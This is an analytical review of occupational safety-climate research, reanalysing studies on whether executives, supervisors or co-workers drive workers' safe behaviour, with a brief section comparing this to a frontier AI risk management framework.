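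If a questionnaire asks an operator whether "management" is committed to safety, she may think of the chief executive, the plant manager or the supervisor who assigned her shift. Researchers do not always specify which managers they mean. *Modeling the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, a study of the oil and gas industry, describes management commitment in one paragraph as involving managers at all levels and in the next as the involvement of top-level management.

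Because of this ambiguity, we cannot tell how much of the −0.30 in the 2010 meta-analysis concerns executives. The researchers sorted results into dimensions mainly by the labels used in the original studies, not by which manager the questions were about. If a label was unclear, they looked at the questions themselves where possible. They also used "organizational" climate for the shared perceptions of any group, from a work team to a whole company, so a study in which teams rated only their own supervisors would count as a study of organizational climate. Zohar's comparison of 53 work groups was such a study.

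The Saskatchewan surveys avoided most of this by asking separately about "top management" and "my direct supervisor". But in organizations with several sites, employees whose site had two or more levels of management rated the site's top managers, who may have been middle managers in the company as a whole. *Safety in the C-Suite* avoided this problem by using only single-site organizations.

Even when survey questions clearly distinguish top management from supervisors, employees tend to rate the two similarly. In one phase of the Saskatchewan project, with more than 5,000 responses, individual employees' ratings of top management and of supervisors correlated at 0.71. Executives who care about safety may choose supervisors who do too. Or employees may judge executives partly by their supervisors, in which case some of the influence that a survey attributes to executives is really that of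 supervisors.

An earlier survey of American fire departments, *Size matters*, also scored the two separately. Across 7,689 people in 125 departments, each additional point for management commitment was associated with 3% lower odds of injury, and each point for supervisor support with 4% lower odds. In "combination" departments, which have both career and volunteer firefighters, only management commitment was related to injury. Executives may matter more where the workforce is mixed, but it is equally possible that the 1,021 people in these departments were too few to reliably detect a small effect of supervisor support.

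### The same view in AI risk management

Proposals for managing AI risk also tend to begin with senior leaders. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that build the most advanced AI models should govern risk. The board would oversee senior management's risk decisions, and independent auditors, isolated from peer pressure, could challenge decisions. Each risk would have an owner responsible for managing it. A team lead could perhaps be a risk owner, but the main safeguard against bad priorities is supervision of the executives.

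The framework would also leave less for team leads to decide under pressure. The company would first define its risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It would then set paired thresholds in advance, so that if a model's measured capabilities reached a certain level, its safeguards would have to reach a matching level. Releasing the model without those safeguards would break a company commitment, so a team lead could not treat it as a judgment call.

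Campos and colleagues also address the problem in the bottling example. They recommend doing most of the risk work, such as modelling how harm could occur and setting the thresholds, before the final training run, leaving only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen risks for the busy period before release. They add that the people searching need adequate time, resources and access to the model. A team lead can ask for these, but executives usually decide whether to provide them.

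Campos and colleagues support their framework chiefly with precedent from established practice in mature industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Precedent is a reasonable guide when nobody has tested the alternatives, and it shows that companies can work under such rules. But an airline also has a board, auditors, regulators, chief pilots and shift supervisors, so its safety record does not show how much the people at the top contribute.

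The aviation example suggests that executives should not make the most important decision, which is how much risk to accept. Campos and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. They would like regulators to set the risk tolerance for AI in the same way. Until regulators do, they argue, AI companies set one through the safeguards they choose, whether or not they write it down.

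## The case that each level's effect depends on the other

On a third view, how much a chief executive can influence an operator depends on the operator's supervisor, and how much the supervisor can influence the operator depends on what the supervisor's own superiors want. The previous two cases assume instead that each level has a fixed amount of influence, which researchers can measure and compare. If the third view is right, there is no general answer to which level decides, because it varies from company to company and even from team to team.

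Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. It differs from mediation, where one factor affects an outcome through another. If all supervisors passed on the executives' wishes equally faithfully, they would mediate the executives' effect without any interaction, because it would make no difference which supervisor an operator had.

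### One policy under three supervisors

Suppose the executives of a bottling plant adopt the policy "stop the job if a check fails". Once an hour, a machine operator tests the interlock, a switch that should cut the power when someone opens the machine's guard. Her supervisor can reinforce the policy, pass on only part of it or contradict it.

A supervisor amplifies a policy when he adds his own authority to it. For example, if a test fails, he stops the line himself, thanks the operator in front of her colleagues and explains to the production manager why the order will be late.

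A supervisor filters management's priorities when he passes on only some of them. He may insist on stopping the line for a failed interlock but let it run with a broken warning light. Filtering can also protect a team. If the production manager phones every hour about a late order, the supervisor can keep the calls to himself so that nobody rushes.

A supervisor can contradict the safety policy by saying, for instance, "keep it running, we'll test it again after the shift". His operators know the policy as well as anyone in the plant, but they also know it does not apply on their line.

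Suppose the executives promise that nobody will suffer for stopping a line. The table gives invented figures for how often each team stops the line after a failed test.

| What the supervisor does | Before the promise | After the promise | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| Filters | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| Contradicts | 10% | 10% | 0 |

In a plant with one team of each kind, the promise raises the average by about 17 points. In a plant where every supervisor amplifies it, the promise raises the average by 35. Two researchers, one in each plant, would correctly report quite different effects for the same act by executives. The promise also makes supervisors matter more, since it widens the gap between the top and bottom teams from 50 points to 85.

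The table simplifies how supervisors behave. The same supervisor may amplify the policy one day and contradict it a few days later, and has less opportunity to do either where detailed procedures cover most of the work.

*Safety role models more effective than incentive programs* (2014), an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports on a survey of more than 1,000 plumbers and pipefitters. Those who believed that both headquarters and their field supervisors took safety seriously were more likely to take the time to work safely. An interaction between the two levels would produce this result, but so would two separate effects that add up. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to test whether the effect of one level's commitment depends on the other's.

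### Supervisors as gatekeepers

In *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers*, Zohar and Luria (2010) compared organization-level climate with group-level climate in risky operations and examined whether the connection between them depended on the supervisor's style. They focused on transformational leadership, in which a leader wins people's commitment through personal example, a shared purpose and attention to each member.

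Teams with transformational supervisors had a better safety climate than the company as a whole when the company's climate was poor. Their members also agreed more closely on how much safety counted when employees across the company disagreed about it. Zohar and Luria concluded that supervisors can act as gatekeepers who protect their teams from harmful priorities set higher up.

For example, suppose organization-level climate scores 2 in one company and 4 in another, and teams under ordinary supervisors score the same as their company. Teams under transformational supervisors score 3 in the first company and 4 in the second. The gap between the companies is 2 points for teams under ordinary supervisors but only 1 for teams under transformational supervisors, so executives' priorities affect the latter less.

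Zohar and Luria found that transformational supervisors kept their teams better informed about the company's priorities, as the supervisors saw them, rather than protecting the teams by keeping quiet. Team members' views of the company were closer to their supervisor's. Such a supervisor might tell the operator, "They want this order out tonight, and you are still going to isolate the machine." The finding also supports the earlier suspicion that workers' ratings of top management come partly from their supervisors.

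The army study, *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, may help explain why members agree more under these leaders. Inconsistent decisions by a leader went with less agreement in the unit, but this link was weaker under transformational leadership, which the researchers attributed to closer relationships between leaders and members. People who know their leader well may see the reason for a decision that looks arbitrary to others.

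Gatekeeping has limits that climate scores do not measure. In the bottling plant, how long a supervisor can protect his team depends partly on how many late orders the executives will accept. The gatekeeper result concerns supervisors who improve on a poor company climate, so it is not evidence about supervisors who make a good one worse.

### The supervisor's own boss

A supervisor's style does not settle what he uses it for. An inspiring supervisor can inspire people to hurry. Zohar (2002), in *The effects of leadership dimensions, safety climate, and assigned priorities*, started from the premise that the priority a supervisor's superiors assign to safety affects how he handles it, whatever his style. (This is a different work from the trial he published that year as *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*.)

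Zohar studied 42 work groups and distinguished transformational leadership from two more businesslike styles, constructive and corrective. Constructive leaders agree on goals with their staff and reward those who reach them. Corrective leaders watch for mistakes and put them right. Transformational and constructive leadership predicted a group's injury rate, while corrective leadership did so only indirectly and under certain conditions. The effects of leadership also varied with the priority that superiors gave to safety, as they should if each level's effect depends on the other.

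The result for corrective leadership makes sense if a supervisor who looks for mistakes mostly looks for the ones that concern his boss. He will correct an operator for a slow changeover if his production manager asks only about output, and for leaving a guard open if the manager asks about guards. His style is the same in both cases, but it is unlikely to prevent an injury unless the manager asks about guards.

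Zohar avoided two common problems by counting injuries after he had measured leadership and by splitting each group's members into separate samples, so that the ratings he compared came from different people. But 42 groups is a small sample for testing whether an effect varies. That usually takes more data than detecting the effect itself, because the researcher has to compare the effect's size in different subsets of the sample.

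Middle managers, not the chief executive, usually assign a supervisor's priorities. Zohar's result suggests that a supervisor's influence depends on the level directly above, but it does not show how much executives several levels up contribute.

### Supervisors who keep their word

An operator who hears her supervisor praise the new policy still has to judge whether he means it. In *Role of Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety*, Peker, Doğru and Meşe (2022) surveyed 389 production workers at a Turkish domestic appliance factory. The workers rated top management on the 16 statements from Zohar and Luria's questionnaire. They also rated their supervisor's behavioural integrity, which is how well his words about safety match his actions, on statements such as "delivers the consequences he/she describes". Finally, they rated their own motivation to work safely, how well they followed safety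 rules and how often they took safety initiatives.

Peker and colleagues expected top management's priorities to be more closely linked to all three outcomes when the supervisor kept his word. They found this for motivation only:

link between top-management climate and motivation = 0.422 + 0.125 × C

C is the supervisor's consistency, in standard deviations from the average. The link was about 0.30 for workers who rated their supervisor's consistency one standard deviation below average, and about 0.55 for those who rated it one standard deviation above.

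The direct links with behaviour did not vary significantly with the supervisor's consistency. Consistency mattered for behaviour only through motivation, since more motivated workers reported safer behaviour. Combining the direct route and the route through motivation, the link between top-management climate and rule-following was 0.44 under less consistent supervisors and 0.56 under more consistent ones. The link was therefore about four-fifths as strong among workers who had a fairly low opinion of their supervisor's word, so if these supervisors filtered the executives' message, they still passed most of it on.

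There are good reasons to be cautious about even this modest result. A model with all three expected interactions did not fit the data significantly better than a model with none. The researchers then dropped the two interactions that had failed and kept the one that had worked, which raises the risk that it was a chance finding. All the answers also came from the same people at the same time.

The factory's 20 work units were also almost identical in motivation and behaviour, with an ICC(1) between −0.005 and 0.02. If some supervisors had reinforced the executives' policy across their whole team while others contradicted it, the units should have differed. The study is therefore better evidence of how individuals see their supervisors than of how supervisors affect whole teams. Workers rated themselves an average of 4.60 out of 5 for following rules, which may have left little room for differences.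 They sealed their answers in envelopes, but the factory's own health and safety staff collected them.

A supervisor can also be consistent in word and deed without putting safety first, if he says that output comes first and acts accordingly. The study cannot show what happens when a supervisor consistently contradicts the executives.

Other research has found interactions for behaviour itself. Peker and colleagues cite a 2017 study of truck drivers by Huang and colleagues, in which ratings of top management and of supervisors interacted in their effect on safe driving, although the two ratings correlated at 0.78. Drivers work alone, so supervisors evidently do not need to be nearby to influence them.

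### Managers in between

Most large companies have several levels between the chief executive and the supervisor, and managers at each level can reinterpret a policy. Suppose the chief executive of the bottling company announces "stop the job if a check fails". The plant manager asks for a weekly list of stoppages to find out which machines need repair. The production manager below him mistakes the list for a ranking of his lines and asks supervisors to phone him before they stop one. The policy that reaches the operator is then "get permission before you stop", although nobody meant to weaken it.

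*The Prevention of Occupational Heat Stress in Sugarcane Workers in Nicaragua* (Pacheco-Zenteno, Glaser and colleagues, 2021) examines a programme at Nicaragua's largest sugar mill. The mill had introduced breaks, drinking water and shade tents to protect cane cutters from heat stress, a main trigger of a kidney disease that has killed tens of thousands of people in the region. The programme worked, but parts of the mill did not carry it out as designed. To find out why, the researchers interviewed 21 of the mill's managers, foremen and health promoters, and two people from La Isla Network, the non-profit that had helped improve the programme.

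Interviewees at every level described top management as highly committed. It had raised the occupational health department to the same rank as human resources, and it kept asking how the programme was going. Yet one area manager said some engineers still resisted, despite "an order from above", because they cared only about production. One of the interviewees from La Isla Network explained how this affected a foreman. If he concentrated on the water, the quality of the cutting fell and his boss scolded him, but if he concentrated on quality, the water, rest and shade suffered.

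The executives had some success when they changed which managers the foremen reported to. The mill moved cutters and foremen from the production departments to human resources, and an area manager said that these foremen now followed instructions more readily. Performance indicators also helped. One manager said he would rather pay a man for a day without work than let him work without protective equipment, because an injury would count against his area.

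Executives can also contradict themselves. The mill that ordered cutters to rest also paid most of them by the amount they cut, and many had worried at first that breaks would reduce their earnings. A foreman who enforced the breaks had to persuade them that following the policy would not lower their pay.

These interviews explain how a message can change on its way down, but not how often or by how much. The researchers did not interview cutters or top managers, and staff have reasons to describe their leaders kindly when the researchers are working with their employer. No one compared similar foremen who stayed in the production departments with those who moved, so the only evidence that the new reporting line helped is a manager's opinion.

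### Co-workers as another link

Co-workers can also change the message after the supervisor has passed it on. When the operator stops the line, her colleagues may have to stay late, and they can thank her for the caution or groan. In *Multilevel approach to organizational and group safety climate and safety performance*, Brondino, Pasini and Silva (2012) measured how workers saw their co-workers' commitment to safety as well as their supervisor's. Their sample was 991 blue-collar workers in 91 groups at five Italian manufacturers.

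Brondino and colleagues found that co-workers' safety climate was one way the levels above influenced workers' behaviour. It was also more strongly linked to behaviour than the supervisor's safety climate, for both individuals and groups. The difference was largest for voluntary participation in safety, as opposed to following rules. That is plausible, because a supervisor can order the operator to run the interlock test but can hardly order her to notice a hazard that nobody has thought of. Whether she speaks up may depend more on how her colleagues reacted the last time someone did.

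The comparison somewhat favours co-workers. If a team works safely, each member will report working safely and will also see colleagues who do. The two answers then agree because both describe the same team's behaviour, not necessarily because one colleague influenced another. Supervisors' ratings lack this advantage because the study does not set out to explain supervisors' own behaviour.

Separate evidence indicates that people form a climate partly by talking among themselves. In a study of 45 infantry platoons, Zohar and colleagues found that platoons with transformational leaders had stronger climates, partly because more of the members communicated with one another. The climate was weaker where communication ran mainly through a few central people. So even a leader's influence on a team depends on what its members tell each other when the leader is absent.

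*Managers, mates and the role of social exchange*, a thesis from Curtin University, modelled the commitment of management, supervisors and co-workers together. Individual safety performance was better in workplaces where people repay the support they receive, and the perceived commitment of the three groups accounted for all of that link. This is consistent with the levels working together, but it does not show that one group's effect depends on another's.

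### What the view rules out

A critic could object that "it depends" is compatible with any result, and the studies above lend this objection some support. Zohar and Luria found that a transformational supervisor mattered where the company's climate was poor, so a good supervisor may make up for bad executives. In the Turkish factory, supervisors mattered more where workers thought well of top management. The published coefficients imply that one standard deviation of supervisor consistency was associated with 0.29 more motivation among workers who rated top management well above average, but only 0.04 more among those who rated it well below.

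The two studies measured different qualities in supervisors. Supervisors who keep their word make a message believable, but that is of little use if the message from senior executives is that safety comes second. Transformational supervisors may promote their own priorities instead. This would reconcile the findings, but it is an explanation after the fact and needs to be tested by measuring both qualities in the same teams.

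Even without settling that question, the view forbids several results:

- Executives' priorities cannot have the same effect on teams whose supervisors enforce a policy and on teams whose supervisors waive it.
- A supervisor's style cannot have the same effect on injuries whatever his own boss wants.
- A new safety policy cannot improve every team equally. Teams whose supervisors contradict it must improve least, unless the other teams were already so safe that they had no room to improve.
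- Two departments cannot respond alike to one policy if one department's manager answers only for output and the other's also answers for injuries.

Each of these results would be unsurprising if senior executives and supervisors had separate effects that added together. Zohar's data from 42 work groups are evidence against the second result. The evidence from the sugar mill fits the view's prediction about departments, but it comes only from interviews with managers.

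The evidence that senior managers' effect depends on supervisors' enforcement is mixed. In the Turkish factory, the direct links between top-management climate and behaviour did not vary significantly with the supervisor's consistency, although they should have if consistency is a fair guide to enforcement. Peker and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Clarke, which found that the link between individuals' perceptions of safety climate and their safety behaviour did not depend on other factors. This counts against the view less than it seems to, because a meta-analysis compares whole studies, and most workplaces have both strict and lax supervisors. If the mix is similar across studies, their averages will be similar even if the link is strong under one supervisor and absent under another.

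## How much of the executives' effect passes through supervisors

Executives can make an operator safer without her supervisor's help, for instance by buying a machine guard. They can also convince supervisors that the company would rather deliver late than have someone hurt, but this makes the operator safer only if her own supervisor acts on it. Supervisors mediate the executives' influence to the extent that it works in the second way.

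The Quebec results could not show how much of the executives' influence passes through supervisors and how much reaches staff directly. Zohar and Luria designed their 2005 study of 36 plants partly to find out how the two levels are connected.

### Seven unannounced visits

The 3,952 workers in the study belonged to 401 work groups in small and medium-sized plants that made metal goods, food, plastics and chemicals. The plants were members of a manufacturers' association, and their managers had to let workers fill in the questionnaire during working hours. About 88% of the workers did so. Managers who give up production time for a safety survey may care more about safety than most, so the sample probably includes few of the plants with the worst safety.

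Over the next three months, observers visited each work group seven times at random moments. They used a checklist of nine kinds of behaviour, such as how people handled machines and whether they wore protective equipment, and scored each group by the percentage of observations in which people worked safely. The average was 66%. A senior safety inspector independently audited the same plants, and the inspector's scores for workers' conduct agreed well with the observers' (a correlation of 0.84).

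Few surveys of safety climate have an outcome measure as good as this one, because observers recorded whether workers were wearing safety glasses, so a worker's good mood could not bias the measure as it might bias her own report.

### The three steps

Zohar and Luria used Baron and Kenny's 1986 procedure to test for mediation, meaning whether supervisors carry the executives' effect on behaviour. Executives must first affect both behaviour and supervisors. If supervisors carry the effect, executives should then make little or no further difference after controlling for supervisors. Each step in the table also controlled for how dangerous the plant's technology and materials were. F compares the variation that a predictor accounts for with the variation left over, so a large F is hard to attribute to chance.

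| Step | Outcome | Predictors | F for organization-level climate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed safe behaviour | Organization-level climate | 12.7 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Group-level climate | Organization-level climate | 41.1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Observed safe behaviour | Both climates | 2.56 (not significant) | 0.19 |

At the third step, group-level climate had an F of 44.3, while organization-level climate no longer had a significant link with behaviour. Zohar and Luria called this complete mediation.

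The term is slightly too strong for the evidence. If executives had no direct effect, an F of 2.56 or more would still occur about one time in nine. That is too often to rule out chance, but it doesn't prove that the direct effect is zero. Estimating the size of each path is more informative.

### Splitting the effect in two

The published correlations are enough for a rough estimate. Organization-level climate correlates at 0.20 with safe behaviour (r<sub>E</sub>) and group-level climate at 0.38 (r<sub>S</sub>). The two climates correlate at 0.41 (r<sub>SE</sub>). The direct path is the link between organization-level climate and behaviour among groups with the same group-level climate:

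direct path = (r<sub>E</sub> − r<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>SE</sub>) ÷ (1 − r<sub>SE</sub>²) = (0.20 − 0.38 × 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.05

The path through supervisors has two stages. The link from organization-level to group-level climate is 0.41. The link from group-level climate to behaviour, among groups with the same organization-level climate, is

(r<sub>S</sub> − r<sub>E</sub> × r<sub>SE</sub>) ÷ (1 − r<sub>SE</sub>²) = (0.38 − 0.20 × 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.36

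Multiplying the two stages gives 0.41 × 0.36, or about 0.15. So about 0.15 of the executives' total effect of 0.20, or roughly three-quarters, passes through supervisors, and the remaining 0.05 does not.

The direct path of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way if we treat the 401 groups as independent. The real margin is probably wider, because groups in the same plant share one organization-level score and so are not quite independent. The data are therefore consistent with a direct path of zero, but also with one as large as the path through supervisors.

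Measurement error, by contrast, makes the share that passes through supervisors look too small. Each group-level score is an average of about ten people's opinions and is an imperfect measure of how the supervisor behaves, so some of what supervisors pass on will look like a direct effect of executives. Zohar and Luria put the reliability of the averages at 0.77 for companies and 0.80 for work groups, where 1 would mean no error. Adjusting the correlations for this raises the total effect to 0.23, of which 0.22 passes through supervisors. On balance, executives seem to have influenced behaviour in these plants mostly through supervisors.

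These calculations give an R² of 0.15 for the two climates together, compared with 0.19 in the published table. The allowance for risk may explain part of the difference. Either way, nearly all of the predictive power comes from group-level climate.

### Why a mediated effect can still be large

Complete mediation means that all of the executives' effect passes through supervisors, whether that effect is large or small. If every order from the executives reached operators through supervisors, and every supervisor carried it out, mediation would be complete and the executives would decide everything.

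In the 36 plants, the percentage of safe behaviour had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If the links between climate and behaviour are causal, raising the organization-level climate by one standard deviation would increase safe behaviour by about 2.6 points in every group. Raising one group's climate by one standard deviation, with the same executives, would increase it by about 4.6 points in that group alone. The supervisor would therefore make the bigger difference to an operator in that group. But the average plant in the study had 11 groups, so the total effect of the organization-level change would be about six times as large.

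Plants differed less in organization-level climate (a standard deviation of 0.36) than groups did in group-level climate (0.72). Each additional point on the five-point scale goes with about 7 percentage points more safe behaviour for organization-level climate and about 6 for group-level climate. Supervisors therefore predict behaviour better partly because they differ more from one another, not because a one-point difference in their commitment goes with a larger difference in behaviour.

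The mediation test also covered only behaviour. The safety inspector scored each plant on 14 engineering matters, such as noise, fire and toxic hazards, which Zohar and Luria regarded as depending on top management's procedures. Organization-level climate correlated with these scores at 0.46, much more strongly than it did with behaviour. Group-level climate correlated with them at only 0.20.

With these figures, the same formula gives a direct path of about 0.45 and a path through supervisors of about 0.01. This is a rough estimate from only 36 plants, but it makes sense because a supervisor usually cannot replace a noisy machine. Executives seem to influence what workers do mostly through supervisors, but their effect on the hazards workers face seems mostly direct.

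### Routine work leaves less to the supervisor

If supervisors pass the executives' priorities on to staff, the connection should be closer where supervisors have less discretion. Zohar and Luria tested this by measuring routinization, or how repetitive work is and how far detailed procedures cover it. Workers rated five statements, including "There is only one way to do my work".

As expected, group-level climate followed organization-level climate more closely where work was routine. If the main published coefficient describes groups with average routinization, such a group would score about 0.9 points higher for group-level climate when its plant scored one point higher for organization-level climate. The figure would be about 1.0 where work was one standard deviation more routine than average, and 0.7 where it was one standard deviation less routine. The difference between more and less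 routine work was statistically significant but small, and allowing for it raised R² from 0.22 to 0.25.

Groups with more routine work also had better group-level climates (r = 0.33) and behaved more safely (r = 0.21). Zohar and Luria suggest that unsafe shortcuts are easier to notice where there is only one correct way to do the job. A supervisor can see at a glance that a guard is open on a bottling line, but may have to ask several questions to find out whether a mechanic isolated the right valve.

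Zohar and Luria also examined climate strength, which is how closely people agree. In plants where workers agreed more about top management, members of each group tended to agree more about their supervisor, though the correlation was only 0.20. This fits the idea that consistent executives make supervisors more consistent. They report that routinization strengthened this link too, but the evidence is weak. The F of 3.80 is just below the usual significance threshold of about 3.87, and the estimate (0.28) is smaller than its standard error (0.31).

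Climate variability, or how much group-level climate differs between teams in one plant, tests discretion more directly. Zohar and Luria expected it to be lower in plants where workers agreed about top management's priorities and in plants with more routine work. Both correlations were negative, as expected (−0.19 for agreement and −0.24 for routine work). They also reported that the two conditions reinforced each other, so teams differed least in plants with both.

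They called these correlations significant at the 1% level, which seems to be a mistake. Climate variability has one value per plant, so there were only 36 cases, and a correlation needs to reach about 0.33 in either direction to be significant even at the 5% level. The table of correlations uses a single threshold of 0.18 for every entry, which suits a sample of about 200. The test of the combined effect has the same problem, because with 36 plants the 0.08 gain in R² could easily be due to chance.

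The theory may still be right, because 36 plants are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. But executives could not rely on this study as evidence that clearer priorities or more detailed procedures would make every team treat safety alike. The finding that group-level climate is more closely linked to organization-level climate when work is routine is better supported, since it draws on differences among 401 groups.

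### Do supervisors mostly improve on company policy?

Zohar and Luria also report that 84.2% of the groups whose climate differed from their company's by at least one standard deviation scored higher than the company. They infer that executives are more tolerant of supervisors who go beyond company safety policy than of those who favour speed, at least as long as the extra strictness does not cost too much.

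In the same paper, workers on average gave their supervisors lower scores than their executives, with a mean of 3.37 for group-level climate and 3.69 for organization-level climate. These averages suggest that supervisors who depart from the executives' priorities do not usually do so in favour of safety.

A rough calculation shows that the figures fit together badly. If group scores followed a bell curve with a mean 0.32 below the company's score and a standard deviation of 0.60, which was typical within a plant, about 6% of groups would score at least 0.60 above their company and about 32% at least 0.60 below it. Of the groups that differed from their company by at least 0.60, about 84% would therefore be lower, which is almost exactly the reverse of the published result.

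Somebody may have reversed the direction when writing up the analysis. Alternatively, the researchers may have compared each score with the average for its own half of the questionnaire, which would remove the gap between 3.37 and 3.69. Even then, if the spread were symmetrical, about half of the deviating groups would score above their company, so 84.2% would still be surprising. The averages may also weight large and small plants differently. Only the original data could show what happened.

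The mediation result does not depend on this, because correlations are unaffected by the difference between two averages. But until someone explains the 84.2%, it is weak evidence that supervisors tend to be more committed to safety than executives. Even if the figure is correct, it supports that conclusion only if a score of 4 means the same for "my direct supervisor" as for "top management", and the two halves of the questionnaire contain different statements.

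### How far plants and teams really differ

A third inconsistency concerns ICC(1), the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between units. Along with each ICC(1), Zohar and Luria give an F value, which is the variance between units divided by the variance within them. Written in terms of F, the formula for ICC(1) is

ICC(1) = (F − 1) ÷ (F − 1 + k)

where k is the number of people per unit. There were about 9.9 workers per group and 110 per plant, and the F values were 4.97 and 4.39. A further check uses the published standard deviations within and between units.

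| Answers about | ICC(1) as published | Implied by F | Implied by the standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors, compared between groups | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Top management, compared between plants | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Both checks suggest that the published figure for supervisors is too low. Differences between groups probably accounted for nearly a third of the variation in workers' answers about their supervisors, rather than a sixth. This strengthens the case that team members share a view of their supervisor and that averaging their answers is reasonable.

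The figure for top management could be anything from 0.03 to 0.22. If it was 0.03, people in the same plant would have disagreed about their executives nearly as much as people from different plants. An average of 110 answers can still be fairly reliable, because individual differences largely cancel out, and the reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.80 match the F values. The mediation result therefore still holds, but it becomes harder to defend the idea that a whole plant shares a perception of its top management.

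### Workers who answer every question themselves

Later studies have mostly lacked independent observers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Individual employee's perceptions of "Group-level Safety Climate"*, surveyed 8,095 drivers from eight American trucking companies, with a response rate of about 45%. This is the truck driver research that Peker and colleagues cite as evidence that the two levels interact.

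Huang and colleagues found that drivers' ratings of top management and of their supervisor predicted safe driving equally well. This allows a rough comparison with the 36 plants, although the study did not present it as a test of mediation. If both ratings had the same correlation with safe driving, whatever its size, and correlated with each other at 0.78, then about 44% of the link between top management and driving would pass through supervisors and the rest would be direct.

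One explanation is that a driver alone on the road gets less of the daily praise and criticism that may make supervisors influential in a factory. She may learn what the company wants about as much from its policies as from her supervisor. Another explanation is that the two ratings were too similar to separate their effects with confidence.

Huang and colleagues found that when a driver rated either executives or supervisors low, the other's contribution to safe driving was stronger. This resembles the earlier finding that inspiring supervisors can protect a team from a poor company climate. It differs from the finding at the Turkish factory, where supervisors who kept their word mattered more when workers thought well of top management. If the pattern is real, no single percentage describes how much of the executives' effect passes through supervisors, because executives have more direct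 influence on drivers who rate their supervisors low.

One level of management may only appear to make up for the other. Each rating also had a curved relationship with safe driving, so that, for example, an extra point might make less difference when a driver's rating was already high. Because the two ratings are so similar, a driver who rates one high usually rates the other high too, and this flattening can look like one level compensating for the other.

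Gao, Chan and colleagues (2016) tested mediation in *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry*. They analysed 1,030 questionnaires from six construction sites in Vietnam run by Chinese contractors, using about half the answers to group related statements and the other half to estimate the paths.

The total link between top management's commitment and workers' safety performance was 0.416, of which 0.325 was direct and 0.091 passed through supervisors. Supervisors therefore accounted for about 22% of the link, compared with about 73% in Zohar and Luria's plants. Gao and colleagues describe their result as similar to the earlier one. Supervisors did mediate the link in both studies, but the proportions are nearly opposite. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the distance between a construction site and headquarters reduces executives' direct influence,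 which seems inconsistent with a direct path more than three times as large as the indirect one.

Part of the reason may be how they measured supervisors. They began with the ten statements from Zohar's 2000 questionnaire but kept only five after the analysis, and these concerned what supervisors expect, not what they do. If executives influenced workers by getting supervisors to praise and correct them more often, some of that influence would have been counted in the direct path.

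Negatively worded statements may also have weakened the path through supervisors. Zohar's questionnaire included some among its expectation statements, and Zohar and Luria dropped such statements from their later questionnaire because workers were reluctant to answer them. If Gao and colleagues kept the original wording, some workers may have skipped or misread the statements about supervisors.

"Direct" also means only that an effect did not pass through the mediator in the model. In a separate analysis, Gao and colleagues replaced supervisors as the mediator with co-workers' care for one another and their communication about safety. The effect through co-workers was 0.243 of a total effect of 0.427, or more than half. Co-workers may therefore account for much of what looked like a direct effect of top management. The shares from the two analyses cannot be added, because supervisors influence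 co-workers too.

### What happens when one person rates everything

The construction workers also rated their own behaviour, on statements such as "I use all the necessary safety equipment to do my job". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. A worker in a good mood can give higher ratings on every question, so the ratings can be correlated even if nobody influences anyone else's behaviour.

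This also changes the balance between the two paths. If the correlations from the 36 plants (0.20, 0.38 and 0.41) were the true values, and a fifth of the variation in every rating came from the worker's mood, each measured correlation would be four-fifths of its true value plus 0.20, or 0.36, 0.50 and 0.53. The direct path would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, and the path through supervisors from 0.15 to 0.23.

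In this example, mood alone makes the direct path about two and a half times as large and raises its share of the total effect from about 27% to 36%. Researchers with a large sample would probably detect a direct path of that size, and those who had found complete mediation with independent observers would report partial mediation instead. Collecting all the answers from a single source could therefore explain some of the difference between Israel and Vietnam, but probably not all of it, because the direct share in Vietnam was 78%.

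Zohar and Luria avoided this problem when measuring behaviour, but not when measuring the link between the two climates. The same workers rated top management and supervisors in the same sitting and on similar statements, so the correlation of 0.41 between the two ratings may overstate how closely supervisors follow executives. If so, executives' influence on behaviour through supervisors is also weaker than the 0.15 suggests.

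### Which came first

A more basic objection is that mediation assumes executives influence supervisors, who then influence workers, but workers may instead judge the executives by their own supervisor. Suppose that executives had no influence, that strict supervisors made people work safely, and that workers with strict supervisors assumed top management was strict too. Organization-level climate would then correlate with behaviour at about 0.41 × 0.38, or 0.16, compared with the actual figure of 0.20.

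Most of the correlation that seems to show executives working through supervisors could arise without any influence from executives. Researchers cannot statistically distinguish the two accounts when they measure both climates at the same time. The reason to believe executives play some part is mostly theoretical, since they set policy and supervisors report to them. The inspector's engineering scores also give some support, because it seems unlikely that a strict supervisor could reduce a plant's noise or fire risk alone.

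It is also uncertain whether safety climate affects injuries or the reverse, since an accident can change what workers think of their managers. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries before the climate survey from those that counted them afterwards. Shared climate had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries (10 results) and −0.24 with later injuries (11 results). They concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries.

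The difference is too small to conclude much from. Before correction for unreliable measurement, the range of plausible values was −0.41 to −0.10 for earlier injuries and −0.37 to −0.07 for later ones, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Beus and colleagues treated overlapping ranges as a sign of no meaningful difference when they compared other subsets of studies in the same paper. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.22 for earlier injuries and −0.33 for later ones, but it mixed individual opinions with shared climate.

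In these figures, safety climate is linked about as strongly to earlier injuries as to later ones, so a survey that compares this year's climate with last year's accidents may be measuring how accidents affect opinions. Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted later injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, perhaps because climates change. Zohar and Luria's three months of observation straight after the survey therefore seem sensible.

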